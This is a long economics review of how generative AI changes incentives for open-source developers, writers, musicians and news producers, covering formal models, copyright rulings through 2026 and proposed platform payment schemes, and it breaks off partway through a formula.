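### When users lose contact with the people who write their software

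The people in these models learn in order to solve their own problems. Open-source developers, who publish code for anyone to use and change for free, often depend on other people noticing their work. Someone who reads a project's instructions or reports a fault may later offer its maintainer a job, hire them as a consultant or buy a paid version. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, study what happens when users ask an AI agent to build software. The agent chooses the packages (ready-made pieces of code), and the user may never learn which ones it used.

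In the model, a developer pays to build a package before knowing how good it will be. Its quality is drawn at random from a distribution in which most packages are poor and a few are excellent. Sharing a package brings a reward for each user but has a fixed cost for documentation and maintenance. Better packages attract more users, so developers share only those above some quality cutoff. Existing packages also help developers build new ones, so a richer collection lowers the cost of adding to it.

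The value that users get from the whole collection is

*U* = *q̄* × *u* × *m*^(1/σ)

where *q̄* is the average quality of shared packages, *u* is how much users can get out of a package of given quality, and *m* is the variety of packages available. The number σ measures how easily one package can replace another. Koren and colleagues set it at about 1.5, so that doubling the variety raises *U* by 59%.

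AI agents raise *u* because they make packages easier to use. But if maintainers earn only from direct contact, their reward per user falls in proportion to the share of use that goes through agents. The next table applies the paper's formulas and preferred parameters to a case where that share is 70%. In the first column of results, only professional developers use AI, and everyone else still deals with projects directly.

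| Change from before AI | Only developers use AI | Everyone uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | 0% | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users (*U*) | +5% | −36% |

When only developers use AI, building a package takes less effort, but the reward for sharing it stays the same. More people start projects, and the competition for users raises the quality a package needs to be worth sharing. The additional projects displace weaker ones, so variety does not change.

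When everyone uses AI, the reward for sharing a package shrinks, so fewer packages earn enough to cover the fixed cost of sharing, and variety falls by 70%. Average quality also falls, as the net result of two opposing effects. A lower reward per user leads developers to share only their better work, which would raise the average. But fewer developers start projects, so weaker packages face less good competition and become worth sharing. The second effect is slightly stronger because a poorer collection of packages makes new software more expensive to build, even with help from AI. The equations in Koren and colleagues' paper therefore imply that the quality cutoff for sharing falls, although they write in their introduction that it rises.

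So the drop in quality comes from selection. Developers in the model don't choose how much effort to put into a package, so none of them works less carefully. The drop is small, and most of what users lose is variety.

Users lose only if the convenience of agents does not make up for the missing packages. In the example, AI makes a package about 1.5 times as useful, but with 70% of use going through agents, it would have to make packages 2.2 times as useful for users to break even. Koren and colleagues base their figure partly on field experiments with coding assistants much less capable than current agents, so the true gain may well be larger. But the gain needed to break even also rises with the share of use that goes through agents, reaching about 4.6 times when that share is 90%.

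The assumption about rewards matters at least as much. Some maintainers receive grants or company contracts that don't depend on how users reach the code. Koren and colleagues calculate that such sources would have to provide at least 84% of maintainers' rewards to keep as many people starting projects as before. However, the same equations imply that about 35% would be enough to keep users as well off as before, even with 45% fewer packages.

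Programmers also write code because they need it themselves, a motive the model leaves out. In comments reported by the software news site InfoQ (2026), Koren notes that Linux and several other major projects began this way. He expects popular packages to keep finding sponsors and small, specialised ones to suffer most, including some that might have become the next Linux. His model cannot show this pattern because its packages differ only in quality.

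Some evidence suggests that use of a software project can rise while users' contact with it falls. For example, downloads of Tailwind, a web-design toolkit, rose while visits to its documentation fell. The press article *who cleans up after the vibe coding party* describes experiments by Koren's group with six coding models. Packages that the models recommended often gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. This supports the assumption that agents let people use software without rewarding its maintainers, but it does not show that maintainers then stop working.

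### When creators' work grows alike

Shared data can become less informative even if people produce as much as ever. Dai and colleagues call one way this might happen the "curse of precision". When an AI model is good, more creators rely on it, their work picks up the same errors and habits, and the next model learns less from each new piece.

In this argument, every work is an attempt to convey some true or ideal answer. Each work contains an error of its creator's own and, if the creator follows trends or relies on AI, an error that many other works share. Training on many works averages out the individual errors, because they point in different directions, but it cannot average out an error common to all the works.

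Suppose an AI firm has a stock *O* of original data, without the shared error, and a stock *C* of imitative data that has it in full. The precision *K* of the resulting model is then

*K* = *O* + *C*/(1 + (*b* + λ*K*)*C*)

Here *b* is the variance of the shared error without help from AI, and λ is the rate at which this variance grows as the model improves and creators rely on it more. Without original data, even unlimited imitative data cannot raise *K* above the point where *K* = 1/(*b* + λ*K*). When *b* = 0.1, this ceiling is 10 if creators don't rely on AI (λ = 0) and about 2.7 if λ = 0.1.

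In this formula, additional imitative data still raises precision, though by less and less, so the ceiling alone does not make a good model worse. Performance declines only if original creators stop supplying data while their earlier work goes out of date. Dai and colleagues argue that this may happen because the AI firm pays everyone the same price and has little reason to raise it as imitative data loses value. They acknowledge that original creators would not leave if the firm could recognise them and pay them more. They also assume that the firm considers only immediate profit. A firm that considered future profit would have a reason to keep original creators in the market.

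The result differs from model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy after repeated training on the output of earlier models. Here, people keep supplying new work. The result also doesn't require anyone to become lazier. At a given price, imitators and original creators put in the same effort, but an imitator's effort adds less new information.

The weakest part of this argument is probably its assumption that better models lead to larger shared errors. If creators copied a model's answers, their shared error would be the model's error, which shrinks as the model improves. Copying would then stop the model from learning anything new, but the information it receives would not keep getting worse. The assumption is easier to defend for style. A better writing assistant might lead more novelists to use the same turns of phrase, and Dai and colleagues count such conventions as errors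 too.

Original data also might not run out. Researchers and journalists often publish for readers, reputation or the satisfaction of the work, regardless of what AI firms pay. AI systems that run experiments or check proofs could also add new findings to *O*. The formula sets no ceiling on original data, so a modest but steady supply could matter more than a very large quantity of imitation.

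## The case that cheaper production outweighs lost effort

Optimists about generative AI can accept that it takes income from creators and that some of them will work less. They argue that the public may still get more good work, because AI lets many more people try, and because there is more reason to make new human work as it gets scarcer. They add that people have always learned from each other for free, and that many creators were never motivated by money.

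### More attempts can mean more hits

*Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2016) compares cheaper production to taking more draws from an urn, because hits are hard to predict. If record companies could forecast perfectly, they would already have released every good album, and lower costs would add only albums slightly worse than the worst one on sale. But their forecasts contain large errors, so some albums they rejected as too risky turn out to be hits.

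The number of new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated what listeners would lose if two thirds of the recent songs disappeared. The loss was nearly twenty times as large when they removed the songs that had looked least promising beforehand as when they removed the ones that actually sold worst. Independent labels, which often release music that the major companies have passed over, also produced a growing share of the best-sellers.

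Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, apply the idea to books written with AI. Each book has a quality δ, which here means whatever leads people to buy it. Consumer surplus, the value that readers get beyond what they pay, is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ*e*^δ)

where the sum runs over all the books on sale and the 1 stands for the option of buying none of them. Because a book's sales are proportional to *e*^δ, a book that is 4 points better than another sells about 55 times as many copies. A few very good books can therefore matter more than hundreds of poor ones.

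The table applies this formula to an illustrative market of 1,000 human-written books, to which AI adds 2,000. The quality of the human books has a standard deviation of 2 points, and half of all potential readers buy one. A hit is a book at least 4 points better than the average human book, and the market starts with 23 hits. The last column gives the share of human books that could disappear at random before readers were worse off than without AI.

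| The 2,000 added books | Hits | Consumer surplus | Human books readers could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average, same spread | 68 | +100% | All |
| Average 1 point lower, same spread | 35 | +45% | 74% |
| Average 1 point lower, little spread (0.5) | 23 | +8% | 11% |

The average quality of all books falls by the same two thirds of a point in the second and third rows, but readers gain far more in the second. A fall in average quality is therefore a poor guide to whether readers are better off. Their gain depends on whether some of the new books are very good, which depends on the spread of quality among those books as well as the average. If AI mostly produces competent, interchangeable travel guides, the third row describes the outcome better, and even a small loss of human work would cancel the gain.

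Entry can also help in the middle of the market without helping at the top. In Reimers and Waldfogel's example, the number of books rises from 200,000 to a million while average quality falls by half a standard deviation. The sum in the formula triples, but the best 700 or so books would be slightly better before the increase. They describe the 200th-best book as better afterward, but the exact values are 3.09 before and 3.04 after. For actual ebooks, they estimate that AI raised consumer surplus by about 7% in 2025.

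### What extra entry can cost

In the formula, another book can never make readers worse off, because *e*^δ is always positive. But real readers have to find the good books among the bad ones. *The Impact of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (2024) describes simulations in which additional AI creators first raise welfare by widening choice, then lower it once the market is oversaturated. Aguiar and Waldfogel leave the time and effort of searching out of their estimates, though they give a reason to think it needn't rise. Traditional radio tested each new song on thousands of listeners at once, whereas an online service can try it on a few people who already like similar music.

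Music may also be a misleading precedent. Cheap recording and distribution let more musicians reach the public, but musicians still wrote the songs. AI affects the writing itself, so there is less reason to assume that the new works have a similar mix of quality to earlier ones.

The more serious objection is that the estimated gain from AI books leaves out work that creators never make. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate this gain by comparing all the books on sale with only the human-written ones. Neither group includes a novel that its author abandoned because the last one didn't sell. Reimers and Waldfogel do check whether established authors release fewer books, which would detect part of this loss, but not the part that occurs when an author publishes as often and spends half as long on each book.

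Unpredictability makes this loss harder to dismiss. If nobody can predict which new books will succeed, we also can't know which departing authors would have written the next hit. Those who leave are the ones who can't afford to stay, not necessarily the weakest, and they may include people whose best work was still to come. The gain to readers is immediate and fairly easy to measure, while the loss could take a decade to appear and would be very hard to trace to its cause.

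### Why people might always keep creating

Another argument is that human creation can fall only so far. It comes from a paradox in finance that Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) described in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Suppose share prices reflected everything that anyone knew. Investors could then learn it all from the price, so nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information, and an investor who did some could profit from it. Grossman and Stiglitz resolve this by having prices reveal research only partly, because random changes in supply also move them. Investors then take up research until the profit from it just covers its cost.

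Jiasun Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, replaces the investors with people who want creative content. Each person can create something new, which is worth *R* to them and costs *C*, or use AI at a lower cost *c*. The value of the AI's output, *r*(λ), rises with the share λ of people who create, because AI learns from their work. The argument then has three steps:

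1. If nobody creates, the AI has nothing to learn from and *r*(0) = 0. Its users get −*c*, so anyone would do better by creating and getting *R* − *C*.
2. If everybody creates, the AI is almost as good as a person and cheaper, so people start switching to it.
3. The switching stops where both choices pay the same, *R* − *C* = *r*(λ) − *c*, which happens at some λ between 0 and 1.

For instance, let *R* = 10, *C* = 4, *c* = 1 and *r*(λ) = 10√λ. Creating pays 6. When everybody creates, the first person to use AI gets 9, but the AI's output loses value as others follow, and the process stops when 49% of people still create. If AI became free to use, the share would fall to 36%. (Li writes that cheaper AI would mean more human creators, but his equation implies fewer.)

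So some people still create in this model, though perhaps few. If AI could do far more with the same human work, say *r*(λ) = 10λ^0.1, only about 3% of people would create.

The result also doesn't look like good news for users. In the numerical example, everyone ends up with a payoff of 6, the same as before AI existed, because people keep giving up creation until the whole benefit is gone. Average payoffs would reach about 6.4 if 73% of people created, but nobody has a reason to be one of the extra creators. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, find that Rogers' paradox also holds when people can copy from an AI for free, and that making the AI cheaper relative to copying other people doesn't help.

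### Where the analogy with finance breaks down

Li's creators make things for their own use, so imitation never reduces what they get from creating. A creator who sells work, such as a novelist, keeps only the part of its value that buyers pay before a substitute appears. If that part is a share *k* of *R*, the creator's net gain is *kR* − *C*, which is negative in the example whenever *k* is below 0.4. Nobody would then create for sale, even if scarcity made new work more valuable, because a creator can't collect that added value when an AI system absorbs the work as soon as it appears.

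Stiglitz himself draws a gloomier conclusion from the paradox in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025), which models news producers who earn advertising revenue from visits. In the model, AI benefits everyone immediately by making existing information easier to use. But it also takes visits away from producers, so they publish less and the stock of current information gradually shrinks. In an example that uses illustrative numbers rather than estimates, raising the share of attention that goes to intermediaries from 20% to 40% cuts the long-run stock by about a fifth, and above roughly 50% the stock falls to zero.

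The same example leaves some room for optimism, because people can get more out of a smaller stock of information. If AI also makes information 40% more usable, and the incentive to produce news depends on how much usable information people already have, people end up better informed than before as long as intermediaries take less than about 43% of attention. AI then helps in the long run if existing information becomes more useful faster than its suppliers lose visitors.

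News may be hit unusually hard. Wei Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, points out that patents, licences, subscriptions and grants also pay for science and industrial research, so losing an audience matters less there. But that protection could weaken if people come to get most knowledge through AI and the people who produce that knowledge lose control over how others use it.

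Jiasun Li acknowledges that his conclusion may fail once AI can learn directly from the physical world instead of from what people write about it. In his model, this means that *r*(0) is no longer zero. If AI can supply content worth 3 without human help, so that *r*(λ) = 3 + 7√λ, the share of people who create falls from 49% to 33%, and everyone still ends up with 6. Once the content AI supplies on its own is worth more than 7, nobody creates, contrary to Li's main result, but everyone is better off than before.

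AI systems already find new results in mathematics, but Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that in other fields, including parts of social science, the world keeps changing in ways that are hard to predict. Somebody still has to observe a local election or a change in how teenagers talk as it happens. The case for cheaper production also depends on whether models still need new human data. In the model in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), AI lowers welfare only if model collapse sets in, and sometimes raises welfare even then.

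### People have always learned for free

Novelists read other novelists' work, usually paying them no more than the price of a book and often nothing. In its reply to a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, which Gans quotes, OpenAI argued that its models learn from the world's information "just as humans obtain a broad education", and that no single source matters much to the result.

Gans compares a person who buys business books, reads them and sells summaries with a developer who buys the same books and sells summaries written by AI. Copyright does not stop the person, and the two activities look alike in his model. He doesn't conclude that AI should automatically be free to do whatever people may do, because the relevant question in both cases is how much the activity harms the author commercially. A person with a newsletter might draw away 1% of a book's buyers, while a summary feature on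 every phone might draw away 40%, and the author's investment in quality would fall in proportion.

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) cites the judge Pierre Leval and the law professor Matthew Sag for the view that copyright deliberately leaves style unprotected. If the first person to paint in a certain manner could own it, later painters would have less freedom, and courts would struggle to tell one manner from another. Critics reply that this rule made sense when imitating a style took years of practice. AI can now produce close substitutes in any quantity, and in many fields buyers pay mostly for the style.

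Liang and Lu's own model also raises a problem for combining this argument with the one about unpredictable hits. They ask whether an AI system could have produced a given output without a particular work in its training data. If extremely unusual works are very rare, the answer becomes yes for almost every output as the collection grows, because other works can substitute for any one of them. If creators regularly produce works unlike anything before, some outputs keep depending on individual works however large the collection gets. Extra attempts are so valuable because they can produce rare, exceptional works, but the claim that no single source matters is least convincing for those works.

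People also learned for free within a system that paid many of those they learned from. In *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (2026), Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet describe how people took their questions to doctors, teachers and newspapers. This was slow and unequal, but it gave the people with the answers a reason to keep producing knowledge. Students who have a chatbot explain a textbook still learn from it, but they may no longer buy it.

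### Creating for reasons other than money

Creators who lose sales to imitation can still enjoy having made something. In the simple model in which effort equals its return, if half of the return is money and half is enjoyment, a 40% loss of money to imitation reduces effort by 20%. Effort would fall by 40% if money were the only return, and it wouldn't fall at all for someone who writes only for pleasure.

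The file-sharing years offer some indirect support. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by 70% after 1999, according to Aguiar and Waldfogel, yet *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* reports that the quality of new music does not seem to have suffered. But making music also became much cheaper, and many musicians earn money from concerts, so this doesn't show that love of music kept them going.

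These motives are also stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Many people write poems without pay, but few will spend six months reading a city's procurement records unpaid. If pay disappeared, the public might have as many works as before but lose most of the expensive, tedious ones that later writers and AI systems rely on for facts.

Income also gives creators time to work. A songwriter who loses half her income may want to write songs as much as ever, but if she takes a day job, she can write only in the evenings and on weekends.

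## The case for letting creators refuse or charge

Creators who lose income to imitation could recover some of it if AI firms needed their permission. On the property-rights view, the law should give creators the right to license their work for training and let the two sides negotiate the price. Supporters rely on the argument in Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, people trade until no further trade would benefit them.

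Suppose a newspaper's archive is worth 100 to an AI firm, and training on it would cost the newspaper 60 in lost sales. If the firm needs permission, it buys a licence for between 60 and 100. If it doesn't, it uses the archive anyway, since the newspaper would pay at most 60 to stop it. If the loss were 140 instead, the newspaper would refuse permission or, where the firm didn't need it, pay the firm between 100 and 140 not to use the archive. The law affects who pays, but under either rule the firm uses the archive only when it gains more than the newspaper loses.

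Coase's argument is about the use of things people already have. Showing how licence income affects future work also requires a model of effort.

Critics usually reply that bargaining is costly. As Dai and colleagues summarise this literature, an AI firm would have to deal with millions of creators, ownership is often unclear or overlapping, and the two sides may disagree about what a work is worth.

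### When the two sides can negotiate

Gans begins with what he calls a small AI model, one that clearly depends on a particular creator's work, such as a chatbot that answers questions about one television series. The creator first chooses the quality of the work. The creator and the AI firm then negotiate over training and payment, splitting the gains equally, and the firm trains its model. Better content lowers the cost of training, and γ measures by how much. As before, ρ is the probability that a consumer can get the content from the AI instead.

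A licence makes the two sides better off together if 2γ is at least ρ. In that case, the creator chooses a quality of

- (1 − ρ)/4 if training is free
- (2 − ρ + 2γ)/8 if the creator can refuse

With ρ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, these are 0.15 and 0.325, compared with 0.25 before AI. The right to refuse raises quality above its pre-AI level because the creator now earns something from the AI firm as well as from readers. Welfare is higher too, since the firm trains on the work under either rule and quality was too low to begin with.

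If ρ is greater than 2γ, the creator and the firm agree that the firm won't train on the work. A creator with the right to refuse then chooses 0.25, as if AI did not exist. A creator without that right pays the firm not to train, and the payment is higher for better work because the firm gives up more. This discourages the creator from improving the work.

Such payments are hard to imagine in practice, because the creator would have to pay off every AI firm, including ones that don't exist yet. Without such payments, free training sometimes produces higher welfare in Gans's equations. With ρ = 0.25 and γ = 0.12, for example, a creator with the right to refuse would use it, because the two sides bargain over their own profits and ignore the benefit to readers. Free training would reduce quality by a quarter, but welfare would be about 1% higher because more people could read the work.

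The right to refuse also protects income only if the AI needs that particular work, as a chatbot about one series probably does.

### When there are too many owners

Large models train on so much material that nobody can tell in advance whose work will matter or who will lose sales. Gans assumes that negotiation is then impossible, so strict copyright keeps all the content out of training and free use lets it all in. If *E* is the average of ρ across creators, free use gives higher welfare when

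γ > *E*²/(2(1 − *E*))

An equivalent condition is that training on the content improves the AI product by more than *E*²/8. If AI replaces 40% of demand for the originals, the improvement must exceed 2%, and if it replaces 80%, the improvement must exceed 8%. These thresholds are low partly because Gans chose formulas that make the AI product worth about eight times as much to society as the content. They would be higher in a field where the original work matters more.

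Gans prefers a third rule, under which AI firms may train on everything, but creators whose losses turn out to exceed some threshold can recover their lost profits. With a threshold near zero, creators choose a quality of about 0.25, as before AI, and the firm still gets all the data. For this to work, the damages must not bankrupt the firm, and creators must be able to prove what they lost. A freelance illustrator, for example, can hardly identify the clients who would have hired them if AI were not available. Damages for lost sales also encourage less quality than a successful licence would, because they give creators no share of what their work adds to the AI.

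### When AI firms need the next round of work

Gans's models end after one round of training. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, add a second round to study when free use leaves a model short of new data. A regulator sets the fee an AI firm must pay for each good human-made work it trains on, and a fee of zero means free use. In the first period, creators of varying skill decide whether to work by hand, use AI or make nothing. In the second, the firm acquires data, improves its model and sells access to creators. Competition keeps the firm's profit at zero, and only good human work improves the model.

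When there is plenty of unused old data, free use leads to the best model, the highest welfare and the highest total income for creators in the second period. Creators gain because many of them are the AI firm's customers. In the paper's simulations, the model becomes so good that nobody still works by hand, so the income total doesn't show how people who prefer working by hand would fare.

The result changes once firms have used up the old data and depend on what people make in the first period. The table shows the model's solution for an AI system whose quality is already 0.9 out of 1. The other parameters come from Yang and Zhang's simulations, in which a creator earns 0.6 from selling a good human-made work.

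| Fee per work | Good human-made works, first period | AI model quality, second period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.912 |
| 0.05 | 0.114 | 0.944 |
| 0.10 | 0.168 | 0.953 |
| 0.15 | 0.144 | 0.929 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.900 |

Without AI, creators would make 0.375 good works by hand. Under free use, nearly all of them switch to AI, leaving the firm little to train on. A fee of 0.10 brings back much of the human work. But at 0.15 the firm buys fewer than half of the works, so creators expect to earn less from the fee. At 0.25 it buys none, and creators behave as if training were free. In Yang and Zhang's simulations, welfare and consumer surplus over the two periods together are also highest at a moderate fee. In the first period alone, a fee can lower welfare because it leads creators to make more work by hand than consumers want.

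The old data also make a fee less effective as an incentive. If a firm can choose from a huge archive, it is unlikely to pick any particular new work, so even a generous fee goes to people who have already done the work and gives creators almost no reason to make more.

These results support charging for training, but they don't show that bargaining would lead to the right price, because the regulator sets the price in the model. Creators in the model choose how to work but not how hard, so the table shows human output rather than effort. Free use also does less damage if AI systems can produce useful new data themselves.

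### Why a dominant buyer underpays

Dai and colleagues argue that, under monopsony, property rights would fail even if bargaining cost nothing.

In a simple example, an original creator's effort *h* costs *h*²/2 and adds *h* to the precision of an AI model. The best effort for society is 1, where a little more effort would cost as much as it adds. A single AI firm can check effort through the quality of the work. It offers a price *p* per unit of effort, and the creator responds with an effort of *p*. The firm's profit, (1 − *p*)*p*, is largest at a price of one half, so the creator puts in half the ideal effort. A higher price would bring in more effort, but the firm would have to pay it on every unit, including those it could have had for less.

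If 100 imitators join, their combined effort *C* adds only *C*/(1 + *C*) to the model's precision, because they follow the same trends and so share the same errors. The first few units of effort are valuable, and later ones mostly repeat them. The figures below are illustrative.

| Creator | Ideal effort | Effort with one buyer | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original creator | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
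| Each imitator | 0.040 | 0.030 | 76% |

The difference comes from how much precision the firm loses by buying less. Each unit it doesn't buy from the original creator lowers precision by the same amount, however far it has already cut back. When it buys less from the imitators, their remaining work overlaps less and each remaining unit becomes more valuable, so the firm stops cutting sooner. With a very large number of identical imitators, the share approaches 79%. Dai and colleagues call this gap the "originality penalty".

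The name could mislead, because the firm in the example still pays the original creator far more than the imitators, 0.50 per unit compared with 0.03. The penalty is a larger shortfall from the ideal. In their introduction, Dai and colleagues attribute it to a preference for representative data, but the buyer in their analysis cares only about precision and values independent work most. Correlation between works doesn't cause the underpayment either, since every creator would put in half the ideal effort even if all the works were independent. Correlation only determines how the shortfall is divided among creators, but this matters a great deal for the model's quality. The original creator's missing effort lowers the model's precision by 0.50, while the missing effort of all 100 imitators together lowers it by about 0.05.

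Having several AI firms does not solve the problem, because a text is nonrival. A creator can license it to every firm, so each firm can rely on the others to pay for the effort. Competition would solve the problem in an ordinary labour market, where an employee who joins one firm is not available to another. Suppose two AI firms each value a unit of the original creator's effort at 1. Each then offers one third, and the creator's effort is 0.67, although the ideal is now 2. Firms would bid more for exclusive data that gave them an advantage over a rival, but exclusivity would keep the work out of the rival's model.

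Income from readers doesn't raise effort to the ideal level either. If the original creator already earns 0.5 per unit from readers, a single AI firm offers only 0.25, because the creator would make part of the effort anyway. Total effort is 0.75, again half the ideal.

Free use is still no better for effort. In Dai and colleagues' model, creators who receive nothing for training do no work at all, so even half the ideal effort would be an improvement. Gans's licence has a similar limit, because equal bargaining gives the creator only half of the value that better work adds to the AI. Property rights can therefore raise effort but still leave it below the ideal level. The size of the shortfall depends on how the two sides set the price, which Coase's argument does not specify.

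### What the law allows in December 2026

American courts decide fair use case by case, considering the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, among other factors. As of 5 November 2026, they had not settled whether AI firms may train on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

Two California rulings from June 2025 show much of the disagreement. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that downloading books from pirate sites was not. Under that rule, an author could earn as little as the price of one copy from each AI firm. The case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved it in July 2026.

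In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had produced no evidence of harm to their market, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) recounts. He stressed that better evidence could have changed the result. A year later, the authors asked him to let them appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026).

The two judges also disagreed about which harms count. Chhabria thought that a flood of competing AI-made books could weigh against fair use even if none of them copied a sentence. Alsup compared that complaint to objecting when schools teach children to write well. This may be the most important legal question for creators' incentives, because new works that serve the same purpose probably take more sales from authors than copies do.

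The first appeal ruling came on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The Third Circuit held that copyright protected 2,243 of these headnotes and that training a rival to Westlaw on them was not fair use (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had obtained the material through another company after failing to get a licence (Stevens & Lee, *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*). In Gans's model, there may be no price that suits both sides when a product is meant to replace the original, which could explain such a refusal.

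The ruling's reach is unclear. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross's tool did not generate content, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel. The judges emphasised that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

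Another dispute is whether lost licence fees count as harm. The trial judge in the Ross case gave substantial weight to harm to a market for legal training data, according to law professor Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights-holders' group, made a similar argument that October in the New York litigation against OpenAI, where the judge had yet to rule on OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial. The argument is partly circular, because AI firms buy some licences in case they lose in court, and a ruling that training is free would shrink that market. Licences for private archives would probably survive, since firms can't get that material any other way.

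Dai and colleagues add that such case-by-case law gives neither side much guidance in advance. This weakens the law's effect on creators' effort, even if they eventually win. An author about to spend three years on a book can't count on income from AI training that depends on a future judge's view of the evidence.

In the European Union, the 2019 copyright directive lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training material, which Yang and Zhang expect to increase the risk of lawsuits. But the bargaining power a creator gets from the right to opt out depends on how much the AI firm would lose without the work. In the example with 100 imitators, one imitator who opted out would reduce the model's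 precision by about 0.002, while the original creator could reduce it by 0.50.

Copyright in AI output also affects incentives. Yang and Zhang report that the US Copyright Office and district courts have repeatedly denied protection to AI-generated works, while courts in Beijing and Changshu have granted it to AI images. The Beijing court did so because the user's prompts and adjustments showed original human input. Weaker protection makes AI-made work less profitable, which gives creators more reason to work by hand. Research that Yang and Zhang cite found that prices for AI-generated art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after a US court ruled that such art could not have copyright. In the table's free-use case, an AI-made work of good quality earns 60% as much as a human-made one. If weaker protection reduced that to 50%, the number of good human-made works would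 rise from 0.025 to 0.13, more than with a training fee of 0.05.

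## The case for paying creators through platforms or collectives

A creator who negotiates alone rarely has much bargaining power, because an AI firm loses almost nothing if one person refuses. Some economists and computer scientists therefore propose replacing individual licences with a payment rule that covers many creators at once. Four such proposals include proofs about how creators would respond.

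| Design | Who pays | What the payer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional allocation | A platform, in users' attention | The quality of each creator's work |
| Revenue sharing for consent | A platform, out of its AI revenue | The quality of the work each creator lets the AI use |
| Minimum-value compensation | A platform, out of its general revenue | The revenue each work brings in |
| Data intermediary | An AI firm, through a collective | Each creator's effort and contribution to the AI model |

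### Rewards that do not depend on rivals

When a creator's work helps a rival in the spillover game, the creator loses attention to that rival. Ohayon and colleagues remove this penalty with a rule they call provisional allocation. The platform sets a maximum share of attention *p*ᵢ for each creator, and the shares add up to at most 1. Creator *i* receives *p*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ, where *Q*ᵢ is the quality of the work. With a maximum share of 0.3 and a quality of 0.5, a creator gets 15% of users' attention however good the rivals are. The platform fills the remaining attention with baseline or AI-generated content.

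Under this rule, rivals affect a creator only through spillovers, which never hurt. This guarantees a stable outcome. Suppose everyone starts at maximum effort and then adjusts. When some creators cut back, the spillovers to others weaken. Extra effort then becomes less worthwhile for those others, so they may cut back too. Nobody ever has a reason to raise their effort again. Because efforts only fall and cannot go below zero, they must settle at an equilibrium. No creator puts in more effort in any other equilibrium, and total quality and every creator's payoff are at least as high in this one as in any other.

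The proof doesn't show that creators will reach this outcome. For example, two creators might make works that are useless without each other, so that both works have quality *x*₁*x*₂. Each creator's payoff is an equal share minus a quarter of their own effort. Full effort by both is an equilibrium, but so is no effort by either, so a community that had stopped creating would not start again. Ohayon and colleagues assume that creators coordinate on the better equilibrium.

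Stability does not guarantee more effort either. In the earlier example of a source and a reuser, the qualities are *Q*₁ = *x*₁/2 and *Q*₂ = *x*₂(1 + *x*₁)/2, and effort costs *x*²/2. If each has a share of one half, the source chooses an effort of 0.25 and the reuser about 0.31. Total quality is then about 0.32, compared with 0.545 when the platform divides all attention in proportion to quality. Even the best pair of shares leaves the total at 0.32, mainly because the two creators together receive only 16% of users' attention and the rest goes to filler.

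The rule does much better in the case where proportional sharing had no equilibrium. In that case, the reuser's work is worthless without the source's, with *Q*₁ = *x*₁/2, *Q*₂ = *x*₁*x*₂ and a cost of *x*/4. Shares of 0.6 and 0.4 make full effort the best choice for both creators, and total quality reaches 1.5, the highest possible. Provisional allocation is therefore most attractive where competition would otherwise drive out a source that others need.

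Choosing the shares is a hard computing problem. In a network of creators whose costs rise at a constant rate, each creator works fully if their share reaches some minimum, and otherwise not at all. The shares total 1, so the platform has to choose whose minimum to meet. Even without spillovers, this is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. With spillovers, each active creator also lowers the minimum that others need, so the value of adding one depends on which others are active. Ohayon and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no fast method can even guarantee a result reasonably close to the best.

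Those are worst cases. When spillovers link creators at random, a simple method comes close to the best result in large groups. It ranks creators by cost and pays the largest group of low-cost creators whose minimum shares can all be paid. In simulations, it already worked well with 100 creators. But the platform still has to know what effort costs each creator and who benefits from whose work.

### Paying for consent

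Keinan and Ben-Porat study a platform that runs its own AI system and asks creators for permission to use their work. The platform pays a fraction *f* of its AI revenue to those who agree, in proportion to the quality of what they share. Creators choose both how good their work is and whether to share it.

Sharing strengthens an AI competitor that takes attention from everyone, so most of the damage falls on other creators. The creator who shares, on the other hand, collects the payment. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that, for any given set of works, a creator gains by sharing when *f* is larger than

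*x*ᵢ/(*X* + *aS*)

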